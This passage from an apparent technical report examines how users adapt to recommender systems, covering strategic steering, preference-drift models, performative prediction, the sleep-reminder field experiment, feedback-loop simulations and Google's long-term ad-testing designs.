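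| What Ana clicks on | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Every film she likes | 50% | 50% |
| Only horror films she likes | 60% | 20% |
| Only comedies she likes | 40% | 80% |

Without the filter, Ana does best by ignoring all comedies, including the four she would enjoy. The platform then classifies her as a horror fan, and 60 percent of its recommendations suit her, up from 50. The platform also gains, because it gets a click whenever she finds something she likes. Cen and colleagues prove that, under a fixed algorithm, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff in a setting like this, where the user and the platform value the same clicks except that the user loses by clicking on disliked items. This guarantee no longer applies if their interests diverge further.

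The platform misjudges the filter when it relies on Ana's record. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, and she likes only one of the five remaining horror films, so the platform predicts that her click rate will fall from 60 to 20 percent. But Ana would respond to the filter by switching to comedies, which she can do because a few still appear at random, and her click rate would rise to 80 percent. The platform would therefore reject a change that is good for both Ana and the platform. If she had been naive, it would have correctly predicted a click rate of 50 percent.

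An A/B test would help only if it lasted long enough. In its first days, Ana would still ignore comedies out of habit, so the results would seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

The general theorem is stronger than the example. For a given algorithm, there can be another arbitrarily close to it, and a user with suitable tastes, for which the prediction is wrong by almost the largest possible amount. This requires the variability of the platform's payoff to stay about the same whatever the platform believes and however the user behaves. The result holds even if the platform's descriptions are rich enough to fit almost any behaviour, so better modelling of the old data doesn't solve the problem. This is a worst case, though, and the theorem doesn't show how often firms encounter anything like it. The theorem also assumes that users know the algorithm perfectly. The authors expect imperfect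 knowledge to make matters worse, but leave that case to later work.

Adding descriptions can even do harm. Suppose the platform adds a fourth description that fits Ana's selective clicking better, but pairs it with a feed she dislikes. She can then no longer steer her feed by clicking selectively, and has to fall back on behaviour that earns the platform less.

Platforms sometimes look for a signal that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post. Once users find out, they start to control it too. Cen and colleagues instead recommend an algorithm that gives users no reason to strategize and guarantees them some minimum benefit. They also suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better channels for feedback. Clicks would then reflect what people want from the item in front of them.

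### A test with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 participants online and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip, restart or jump around within each song. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what the experimenters had told each group.

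Before the first session, half the participants read that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them afterwards. The other half read that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, a third of participants learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third learned that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest were told nothing about a change. The table shows the average effects on behaviour in the second session, with standard errors in brackets.

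| Outcome | Told that likes count more | Told that listening time counts more | Told to expect recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 (1.0) |
| Clicks on other controls | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 (2.6) |

People told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those told about listening time rated 6.4. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently sampling more music to give the algorithm more data.

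Participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time gave fewer ratings, although their instructions never mentioned ratings, and that people expecting recommendations used controls that no instruction mentioned. This is persuasive evidence against simple obedience, but less persuasive evidence that people tailored their signals to the algorithm in order to get better recommendations. If they did, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues looked for this interaction and found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people may carry over habits from real services whether or not anything is at stake. Another possibility is that the promise of recommendations just made participants more attentive.

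Both older and younger participants steered. Participants over 35 who expected recommendations gave 4.4 more ratings than those who did not, while younger ones mainly skipped more. The difference in ratings was 4.7 among frequent users of music services and 1.5 among infrequent users, which fits the idea that people steer more when they have more to gain.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on real platforms. About 47 percent clearly did, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are uncertain because the question included examples of steering and ChatGPT sorted the answers. Across ten separate ChatGPT sessions, the 47 percent figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

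The individual answers are more informative than the total. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others withheld a like from a song they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link would not affect their recommendations. Several used private browsing. One gave likes to videos they disliked, and left the room with things playing, to stay unpredictable. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to make their feeds match their identities, and partly to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalized groups.

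Users can start steering an algorithm within minutes when they know what it tracks, as in the music experiment. On a real service they have to work that out, which presumably takes longer. Steering typically shows up as a mismatch between signals, such as when a user likes a song but skips it, or watches a video to the end and then rewatches it without liking it. Behaviour may also shift abruptly after news about what the algorithm tracks, before the content has changed. A firm can mistake all of this for taste. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more likes because users dislike its suggestions and are trying to steer it towards something else.

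### When tastes change

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, offer a simple model in which recommendations change what people like. A list of numbers, the vector p, describes a person's tastes, and another vector q describes an item. Both have length 1. The person's affinity for the item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each recommendation, tastes change in two steps:

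1. Add η(p·q)q to p, where η sets how impressionable the person is.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.

If the person likes the item, p moves towards it, and if they dislike it, the inner product is negative and p moves away. Psychologists call this pattern *biased assimilation*.

A user who loves chess videos and slightly likes cooking videos might have preferences p = (0.20, 0.98), where the first number is the affinity for cooking. If the feed offers only cooking, q = (1, 0), and η is 0.1, the first video adds 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the cooking number. This gives (0.22, 0.98), which rescaling barely changes. Each increase in affinity then makes the next one larger.

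| Cooking videos seen | Affinity for cooking | Affinity for chess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

A person who starts with a slight dislike of cooking, at −0.20, moves equally fast in the other direction and reaches −0.96.

In this model, a recommender can push ratings towards the maximum by repeating any item that the user likes at all. Rising ratings therefore don't prove that the system found what the user wanted. If the system gives each person the item closest to their tastes, people with slightly different tastes converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

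They also show how a system could leave users' tastes roughly unchanged. It would pick items at random from different sides of a user's original tastes, weighted so that their effects on those tastes cancel out. This requires that the catalogue be varied enough, that users become less impressionable over time, and that the system know their original tastes.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. The rescaling forces interest in chess to fall as interest in cooking rises, and the model leaves out boredom and everything else in a person's life. In Dean and Morgenstern's version, tastes stay put when the recommendations stop. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, instead assume that people drift back towards their original opinions once they stop clicking. A firm could check which happens. In their simulations and proofs,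 users who notice their opinions shifting can limit the shift by clicking less often, which would look like fading interest in a firm's logs. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, find that an algorithm that mostly repeats what has worked can polarize tastes more than one that keeps trying other things.

### Field evidence on preferences

A convincing test would assign people at random to different recommendations for a while, then give everyone the same choices and see whether the groups still want different things. Field experiments usually either omit the last step or can't separate changes in what people want from changes in the product.

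Netflix has run something close to the first half of this experiment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix replaced some randomly chosen recommendations with titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, to measure how recommendations redirect viewing. To learn about tastes, it would have to restore the usual recommendations and keep tracking what each group chose.

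A lasting change in viewing may not reflect a change in tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform boosted, between 1 and 5 a.m., clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among users who received the boost and stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The paper suggests that many of these users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to reveal this. In the notation used earlier, this would mean that v(t) changed much more than s(t). The evidence is that related videos took up more of the feed after the campaign, though a week of extra celebrity clips could also have changed some users' tastes.

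Surveys reflect people's preferences better than clicks do, but their results are mixed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) varied how much hostile political content people saw. Showing less of it reduced anger by about 5 points on the survey scale while people were using the feed, and showing more increased anger by about as much. Neither effect on emotions was detectable after the experiment. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared a week of Twitter/X's algorithmic timeline with a week of posts in time order and found that people's attitudes changed less readily than their behaviour.

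The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment on X, summarized in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). Moving users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but moving others in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. If the algorithmic feed affected people only while they were looking at it, moving them off it should have had the opposite effect. Part of the explanation is that users of the algorithmic feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and kept seeing their posts after moving to the chronological feed. The change of opinion may therefore have depended on continuing exposure. Neither switch affected partisanship or hostility towards the other side.

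Another possible explanation is that users' choices changed but their tastes did not. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a person with fixed tastes who doesn't fully know them and learns by trying things. If the person always encounters several things together, it is hard to tell which of them they enjoyed. Their evaluations can then shift and contradict each other, much as they would if exposure were creating new preferences. Someone who comes to love opera through a recommender may have discovered that they would always have enjoyed it. In this model, a designer can still harm people by bundling items so that people keep overrating some of them.

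Recommendations clearly change what people watch and do, and one experiment found a shift in political opinions that persisted after the switch. None of these experiments establishes a lasting change in what people enjoy. For entertainment, the sceptic has the stronger case at present, mostly because the right measurement is missing. Taste change remains possible, but a judge would need at least weeks to check for it, and couldn't use ordinary logs to distinguish it from self-discovery or an improved recommender.

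### People who leave and people who join

A change in who uses the product can look like any of the other adaptations. Suppose a feed has 500 enthusiasts who click 10 times a day and 500 casual users who click twice, for an average of 6 clicks per user. A redesign annoys the casual users, and half of them leave. The average among the remaining 750 people rises 22 percent to 7.3, even though nobody clicks more and total daily clicks have fallen from 6,000 to 5,500.

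Some people leave after one bad session, but many leave gradually over months, and newcomers may arrive in large numbers after a launch or a popular video. The sign of this turnover is that the average for current users moves while the average for the same people over time does not. A firm that counts departed users as zeros avoids the error in the example. People who leave during an A/B test cause a related bias, which a later section covers. Users may also leave strategically, as when they cut back to protect their tastes, and a new account may belong to an old user who wanted a fresh start.

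### Adaptation to chatbots

When a chatbot remembers its users, it is harder to separate the person's adaptation from the product's. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a user is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot at the 500th interaction than at the tenth, partly because of what the user has told it. Two people on the same model version v are therefore using different products, which each has helped to shape.

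Their paper presents a conceptual framework and no new data, but it cites studies of how people change. A longitudinal interview study found that people's relationships with a companion chatbot deepened over time, with more trust and more disclosure. A four-week randomized experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. In a survey, frequent users tended to be more emotionally attached, and more attached users tended to report both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show which came first.

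Long-term users can react strongly to a new version. Fabes and colleagues cite studies of users who grieved when an AI companion changed or disappeared. They also note that an unannounced update or a new policy can alter how the relationship feels without the user realizing that the company made a change. The user might then blame themselves or the chatbot. These studies show that the reaction exists, but not how common it is among people who use a chatbot for practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

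Long-term users have something to lose when a system changes, since they have learned which requests work and how to phrase them. Their complaints about a new version could mean that it is worse, that their old skills no longer fit, or that they miss the old one. Evaluators can investigate by randomly assigning both newcomers and long-term users to the two versions. If newcomers prefer the new version and long-term users prefer the old, then adaptation explains at least part of the complaints. If the long-term users come to accept the new version within a few weeks, they were probably relearning how to use the system.

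### Diagnostic signs

| Possible explanation | Look for | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users learned what to attend to | Responses vary with past exposure to that type of item, and recover slowly after a reversal | Users also abandon items of that type that they searched for |
| Users are steering the system | Ratings contradict viewing, or change when users hear how the algorithm works | Behaviour is the same in private browsing or when recommendations are off |
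| Tastes or habits changed | Groups with different past feeds still choose differently from an identical menu | The difference disappears once both groups have tried the same things |
| The population changed | Averages move for current users but not for a fixed group | The same people change by as much as the average |
| The product changed, and users did not | The feed's content shifts before behaviour does | Behaviour differs even when the content is identical |

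## Following users' behaviour back into retraining

All of these adaptations show up in the logs that firms use to train the next model. That model may then predict that Ana dislikes comedies because she ignored them to steer her feed, or that viewers will watch two hours of video an evening because they have got used to doing so. Each model is therefore trained partly on the effects of earlier ones, and its predictions can become very accurate whether or not users are any better off.

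### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the mathematics of this process. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome that it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so the paper writes D(θ) for the data that appear once a firm has deployed a model with parameters θ. Let L(θ′, θ) be the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ′), in other words on the data that model θ′ produces. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data from the last one:

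θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes L(θ(t), θ)

The paper distinguishes two kinds of model:

- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it minimizes L(θ*, θ) over all θ. It is the best fit to the data that it has itself produced, so retraining returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes L(θ, θ). It has the lowest loss of any model once each model's effect on the data is counted.

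Suppose a video service predicts how many hours a viewer wants to watch each evening and queues that much video. At first she wants one hour. After each deployment, she wants one hour plus half of what the service last queued. The model always predicts the last amount it observed.

| Deployment | Hours queued | Hours she then wants | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
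| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 0.001 |

The error approaches zero, and the amount she wants approaches two hours. A model that queues two hours is performatively stable, because she then wants 1 + 2/2 = 2 hours, so retraining doesn't change the model.

The viewer now wants twice as much video as she did at the start, and a firm that tracked accuracy would see steady improvement. The accuracy figures would be the same whether she had found programmes worth an extra hour or had just got into the habit of staying up, because the error measures how well the version v(t) matches her later state s(t+1) and does not include her benefit b.

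### When retraining settles down

Retraining settled down in this example because the viewer's response was weaker than the change that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues generalize this with three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
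- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

If two models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss on those data differ by at most βεd. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of movement in the parameters, the two retrained models can differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together whenever

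ε < γ/β

Under this condition, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The viewing example uses squared error as the loss, so γ/β is 1. Since ε is 1/2, each round halves the remaining distance to the stable model. If the viewer instead wanted one hour plus 1.2 times the amount queued, the hours would go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep rising until no time was left in the evening. Perdomo and colleagues use similar examples to show that their guarantee can fail once ε reaches γ/β.

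A stable model may still be far from optimal. Suppose the service queues the same amount for everyone. Half of its viewers always want one hour, and the other half want one hour plus whatever the service last queued. The average is the same as before, and predicting the average minimizes the squared error, so retraining again ends at two hours. Half of the viewers then want one hour and half want three, so every prediction is off by an hour and the mean squared error is 1.

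If the service queued one hour every evening, half of the viewers would want one hour and half would want two. The mean squared error would be 0.5, the lowest possible. Retraining moves away from the one-hour queue because it treats the data as fixed, and the best fit to an even mix of ones and twos is 1.5.

Even the optimal model is optimal only for prediction, and it does well here by keeping viewers predictable, the incentive that worried Krueger and colleagues. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model is within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the data, so the two are close when sensitivity is low.

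These results apply only loosely to real products. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. Writing the data as D(θ) also assumes that users respond only to the current model and have finished responding before the firm retrains. The notation s(t+1) = f(s(t), v(t)) allows for users who are still adjusting to last month's version when the next one arrives.

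### Whether users or the model adapt faster

The outcome of retraining can depend on whether the firm updates its model faster than users adapt to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied this for people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, as loan applicants might do to raise a credit score. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the firm first commits to a model and people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time, and showed that a firm can reverse this order by updating faster than people adapt, so that in effect people lead and the firm responds.

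An invented game between a music service and a listener shows why this matters. Each cell gives the payoffs.

| | Listener samples new songs | Listener skips new songs |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of mostly new songs | Firm 3, listener 2 | Firm 0, listener 0 |
| Feed of mostly favourites | Firm 1, listener 1 | Firm 2, listener 3 |

The feed the listener ends up with depends on how quickly each side adapts, even when their aims do not change. If the firm retrains once a year and the listener adapts within days, the firm finds out how she ends up behaving under each kind of feed. It gets 3 from new songs and 2 from favourites, so it chooses new songs. If the firm instead retrains every hour and the listener changes her habits only every few months, she finds out what feed each habit brings her. Skipping new songs gets her favourites, worth 3 to her, and sampling them gets her new songs, worth 2,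 so she skips them.

Leading helps each side in this game, but Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which both the firm and the people did better when the people led. Their result also requires the slower side to compare the eventual outcomes of its choices. The video service in the previous example fits only the latest data, so it would end at two hours however long it waited between rounds.

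Products probably differ in whether the model or its users change faster. Yandex Music updates its model much faster than most people change their listening habits, whereas GPT-4o changed slowly enough for many users to learn how to prompt each version before the next one was released.

Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani (2018), in *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests*, simulated a recommender that changes users' interests while assuming that they are fixed. It chooses among five websites covering four topics. The site that mostly covers topic 4 pays the recommender 400 per accepted visit, and the others pay between 100 and 150. The user starts out equally interested in every topic but is naturally inclined towards topic 4, and seeing a topic more often raises interest in it. The recommender ended up choosing the highest-paying site 96 percent of the time, whether the user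 adapted faster or more slowly than it did. Interest in topic 4 rose above 0.9 within 50 sessions when the user adapted faster, but stayed below 0.9 when the user adapted more slowly. Revenue was also higher when the user adapted faster.

Meshram and colleagues present these as different long-run outcomes, but the slower user may still be changing. Under the paper's update rule, about 16 percent of that user's starting interests would remain after 50 sessions, enough to keep interest in topic 4 below 0.9. The example shows that how fast users' interests change affects what they want for a long time, but it is weak evidence that speed affects the interests they end up with.

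### The sleep-reminder experiment

The most relevant field evidence comes from the short-video experiment mentioned earlier, in which a campaign intended to get people to go to bed had the opposite effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign.

The platform, one of the largest in China, had 28 celebrities record the sleep reminders in videos that were mostly under 30 seconds long. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it boosted these videos for a randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a constant to the score of every reminder video until one appeared in the user's feed, so each person received at most one boosted video. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group.

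Only 18.5 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group, because many people in the boosted group were asleep or saw other videos instead. The first column of results below therefore averages over many people whom the campaign never reached. The second column estimates the effect on those who received a reminder only because of the boost, assuming the boost did not affect anyone else.

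| Outcome during the campaign | Everyone assigned to the boost | Users who got a reminder because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Duration of videos played | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Live-stream viewing | no clear effect | no clear effect |

It is surprising that one short clip could nearly double someone's late-night use. Luo, Yao and Zhang also call the effects unusually large for an intervention that changed at most one in 400 of the videos recommended in a day.

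The effects also outlasted the campaign. Measured by week, the boosted group's late-night use was 13.8 percent higher during the campaign, 6.9 percent higher the week after, and 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, though with weaker statistical support, and then showed no clear difference. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use may have fallen by about 2 percent, as the platform had hoped, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance.

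### The forced-exploration account

The researchers suspect that the recommender had shown many users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. Routine data never correct such a mistake. The boost forces the system to explore by showing a user something it would otherwise have left out, and her response changes what it recommends after the boost ends.

In their formal model, the system's estimate of the user's taste for a category is m, and the true value is θ. New data move this estimate by ω(θ − m), where the weight ω is larger when the data are more informative. Because updating is costly, the system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold.

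Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. If routine data have a weight of 0.1, the belief moves by 0.04 and the recommendations stay the same. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the belief moves by 0.2, and the system increases the category's share of the feed from 0.2 to 0.4.

Before the campaign, such a system resembles a performatively stable model, since retraining it on the data it produces leads to the same recommendations. They stay the same because the system never collects the data that would show its mistake. Steady recommendations are therefore no better evidence that a feed suits its users than accurate recommendations are.

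### Rival explanations

The campaign might instead have worked directly on users, either by persuading them that late-night viewing was enjoyable or because the clips were new and exciting. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that such effects should fade quickly and be limited to content similar to the clips, but late-night use stayed higher for two months and the mix of videos shifted across many of the 38 content categories. Live streams, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, showed no effect, which also counts against a general increase in attachment to the app.

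Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the clips acted as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from the share of recommended videos that people played. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained more of the recommendations, and the relationship was strong (p < 0.001). People also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but this increase was not clearly related to celebrity content (p = 0.23). Advertising should have raised interest mainly in celebrity and similar videos, so the researchers think it more likely that the system got better at choosing videos within every category.

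This is reasonable evidence that advertising isn't the full explanation, but it is weaker than the two p-values make it look. Finding a clear relationship in one analysis and an unclear one in another doesn't establish that the two relationships differ, and the researchers don't report testing the difference directly.

Their last check divides users into five groups by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. If the explanation is right, the system should have learned most from the campaign about users in the middle groups, for whom its predictions were least certain. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.1 and 1.7 percent, and did not change in the group that had received the most. However, none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so this check adds little support for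 the explanation.

### Whether retraining was the cause

The platform assigned the boost at random, so the experiment shows that the boost increased late-night use. The results are consistent with the claim that retraining made the increase last, but they don't establish it, because nobody randomized retraining or observed the model's weights. The researchers infer from changes in the system's recommendations that it learned.

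Those changes have other possible causes. Even a model with fixed weights recommends different videos when a user's recent history changes, as Netflix's homepage model does within a visit. Because this platform's ranking also depends on the time of day, people who stay up later may see more of what it usually shows at night.

The detailed results are consistent with the second possibility. Games gained the most. Their share of recommendations was 3.9 percent higher both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks. Celebrity entertainment's share rose only 1.5 percent during the campaign and 0.6 percent afterwards. If the system had mainly learned that people like celebrities, one might expect celebrity entertainment to have gained more than games. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the night would help distinguish the explanations.

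The platform could have isolated the effect of retraining by adding a second random assignment to decide whose responses to the campaign entered the training data. If late-night use stayed high only among boosted users whose responses the model had learned from, retraining would be the likely cause. This would need a separate model for each group. In the actual experiment both groups shared a model, which may have made the measured effects too small (a problem covered in the section on testing while models keep changing).

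The result is also weak evidence about whether users benefited. Luo, Yao and Zhang interpret the extra viewing as a sign that the feed matched people's tastes better, but they had no measure of sleep or wellbeing. A feed that matches tastes better may still be worse for someone who stays up watching it until 3 a.m. and has to get up at seven.

### Simulations with monthly retraining

Simulations can cover years of retraining and vary one condition at a time, but they rely on assumptions about how users behave. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) began with the real purchases of about 2,200 Amazon customers, then simulated two years of shopping with several recommendation algorithms, retraining each one every month. The *adoption rate* is the probability that a simulated customer picks from the recommendations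 rather than from a set of products she already knows or finds on her own.

At the end of the two years, customers who always followed recommendations spread their purchases more evenly over the products they bought than customers who never did. Their *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when someone buys every product on their list equally often and approaches 1 when a few products dominate, was 11 to 35 percent lower, depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, sales across the whole store became more concentrated on a few products. Customers' purchases became about twice as similar to each other's with an algorithm called LightGCN, but less similar with NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm.

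*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about individuals. It added listening data from the music service Last.fm and tracked the results month by month. Consumption was again often more even at higher adoption rates. But at any given adoption rate, each person's consumption became less even over time, so the paper calls the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

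That conclusion goes too far as a claim about the recommender's effect. Consumption became less evenly distributed at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed recommendations, so part of the decline in evenness must come from elsewhere in the simulation. One likely source is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 percent of the options from products popular overall and another 40 percent from the person's own past favourites. Comparing different adoption rates over the same months would better isolate the effect of recommendations.

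The choice of measure also matters, because the Gini coefficient doesn't show whether someone is trying new things. Someone who has bought three products once each has a coefficient of 0. If she then buys one of them three more times and tries a fourth product, the coefficient rises to 0.32. Conversely, on the Last.fm data, an algorithm called SpectralCF made individual listening more even, but it mostly redistributed plays among music that people already listened to.

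Concentration rose much more on the Amazon data than on the Last.fm data. On Amazon, going from no adoption of SpectralCF to full adoption raised the Gini coefficient for the whole store from 0.71 to 0.95, and with three of the algorithms customers became more than twice as similar. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little, and similarity rose by at most 15 percent. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the music catalogue, which is so much larger relative to its audience that listeners overlap less to begin with. In both datasets concentration grew more slowly over time, much as each retraining changes a model less when it approaches a stable one.

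The two papers also got different results for the same store, Amazon. In the 2025 paper, full adoption made individual purchases clearly more even with every algorithm. The 2026 paper, which selected customers differently and tested a partly different set of algorithms, found only mild effects, and with some algorithms purchases were slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates. The finding that sales become more concentrated was more consistent between the papers, at least for this store. It also agrees with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, in which recommendations at an online retailer made individual purchases more diverse and overall sales less diverse.

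Both simulations leave out several of the adaptations described in the previous section. Simulated customers never leave or try to steer the recommendations, and they buy exactly as many items each day as the real customers did, so a recommender can't make them buy more. The 2025 paper leaves the frequency of retraining to future work, and neither paper compares a retrained recommender with one that stays fixed after launch. The simulations therefore show what can happen when people follow a recommender that is retrained every month, but not how much of the effect comes from retraining.

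## Testing the long-run effect of a single change

Suppose a search engine adds one advertisement to its results page. To measure the effect once users are used to it, the firm can run a long A/B test in which the change stays the same throughout. (Tests in which the product or its models keep changing need extra precautions, which the next section covers.) After three months, the difference between the two groups still combines the direct effect of the new page with the effect of what its users have learned.

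### Separating the direct effect from the learned one

In the notation used earlier, v is the old version and v′ the new one. Let s be the state of a user accustomed to v, and s′ the state of a user after months on v′. The long-run effect on the metric, m(s′, v′) − m(s, v), is the sum of two parts:

- direct effect = m(s, v′) − m(s, v)
- learned effect = m(s′, v′) − m(s, v′)

The direct effect is the difference between pages for the same kind of user, and the learned effect is the difference between kinds of user on the same page. The table uses invented figures for ad clicks per 100 searches.

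| | Usual page today | Page with more ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Users accustomed to the usual page | 10 | 12 |
| Users who have had more ads for three months | 9 | 10.8 |

The extra ads raise clicks from 10 to 12 on the first day. After three months, an ordinary A/B test compares 10.8 clicks with 10 and shows a gain of 0.8. The learned effect is 10.8 − 12, or −1.2.

The shrinking of the gain from 2 to 0.8 is not enough to measure the learned loss, because the direct effect also changes over time. If a shopping season raised the direct effect to 3, users accustomed to the usual page would click 13 times on the page with more ads. Users with three months' experience of the extra ads would click 11.7 times, again 10 percent less. The A/B test would then show a gain of 1.7, only 0.3 below the original 2, so the learned loss would look like 0.3 when it was really 1.3.

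*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google dealt with this problem for the ads on its search results. The researchers wanted to measure "ads blindness" and "sightedness", the lasting falls and rises in users' tendency to click on ads. They found it basically impossible to correct for changes in the direct effect with a statistical model, because too many things could alter that effect and the learned effects were small, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

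Their simpler design adds a *post-period*. When the A/B test ends, both groups get the same page, and the firm keeps comparing them. This is an A/A test, which firms normally use to look for faults in their experiment software, since two groups treated identically should behave alike. After a long A/B test, a difference shows the effect of what each group saw during the test. In the example, the firm would compare 9 clicks with 10, a difference of −1. This differs from −1.2 because the usual page has fewer ads to ignore, but both are falls of 10 percent. Google also ran an A/A comparison before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

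The drawback is that the firm learns nothing about user adaptation until the test ends, which can take months. The difference presumably also starts to fade once everyone sees the same page, so the firm has to measure it soon after that.

The *cookie-cookie-day* design gives results along the way. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. The design works as follows:

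1. Choose a random group of cookies and give them the new version every day.
2. Keep a much larger pool of cookies on the old version.
3. Each day, draw a new random sample from the pool and give it the new version for that day only.
4. Compare the group from step 1 with that day's sample.

Both groups see the new version on the same day, so a shopping season affects them alike, but they differ in how often they have seen it before. In the example, the comparison is between 10.8 clicks and 12. If the pool is fifty times the size of the daily sample, each member sees the new version about one day in fifty, which is too rarely to get used to it.

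### The learning curve, and what Google decided

Google plotted this daily difference for ten changes to the number of ads or the way it ranked them. In each case users' willingness to click approached a new level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the data reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−rt))

where L(t) is the learned effect after t days, L∞ is its eventual size and r is the learning rate. A firm that already knows r can estimate L∞ from an early measurement by dividing it by 1 − e^(−rt). If a quarter of the learning has happened, the firm multiplies the early result by four, which also multiplies its error by four.

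*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), the conference paper behind this account, traces blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked on, including each ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. The researchers built a model that predicts the learned effect from short-run measures of quality. They had few cases to train it on because each required a separate study that usually took about three months. The effects of changes to the visual design of the page showing the ads were much harder to predict.

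In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

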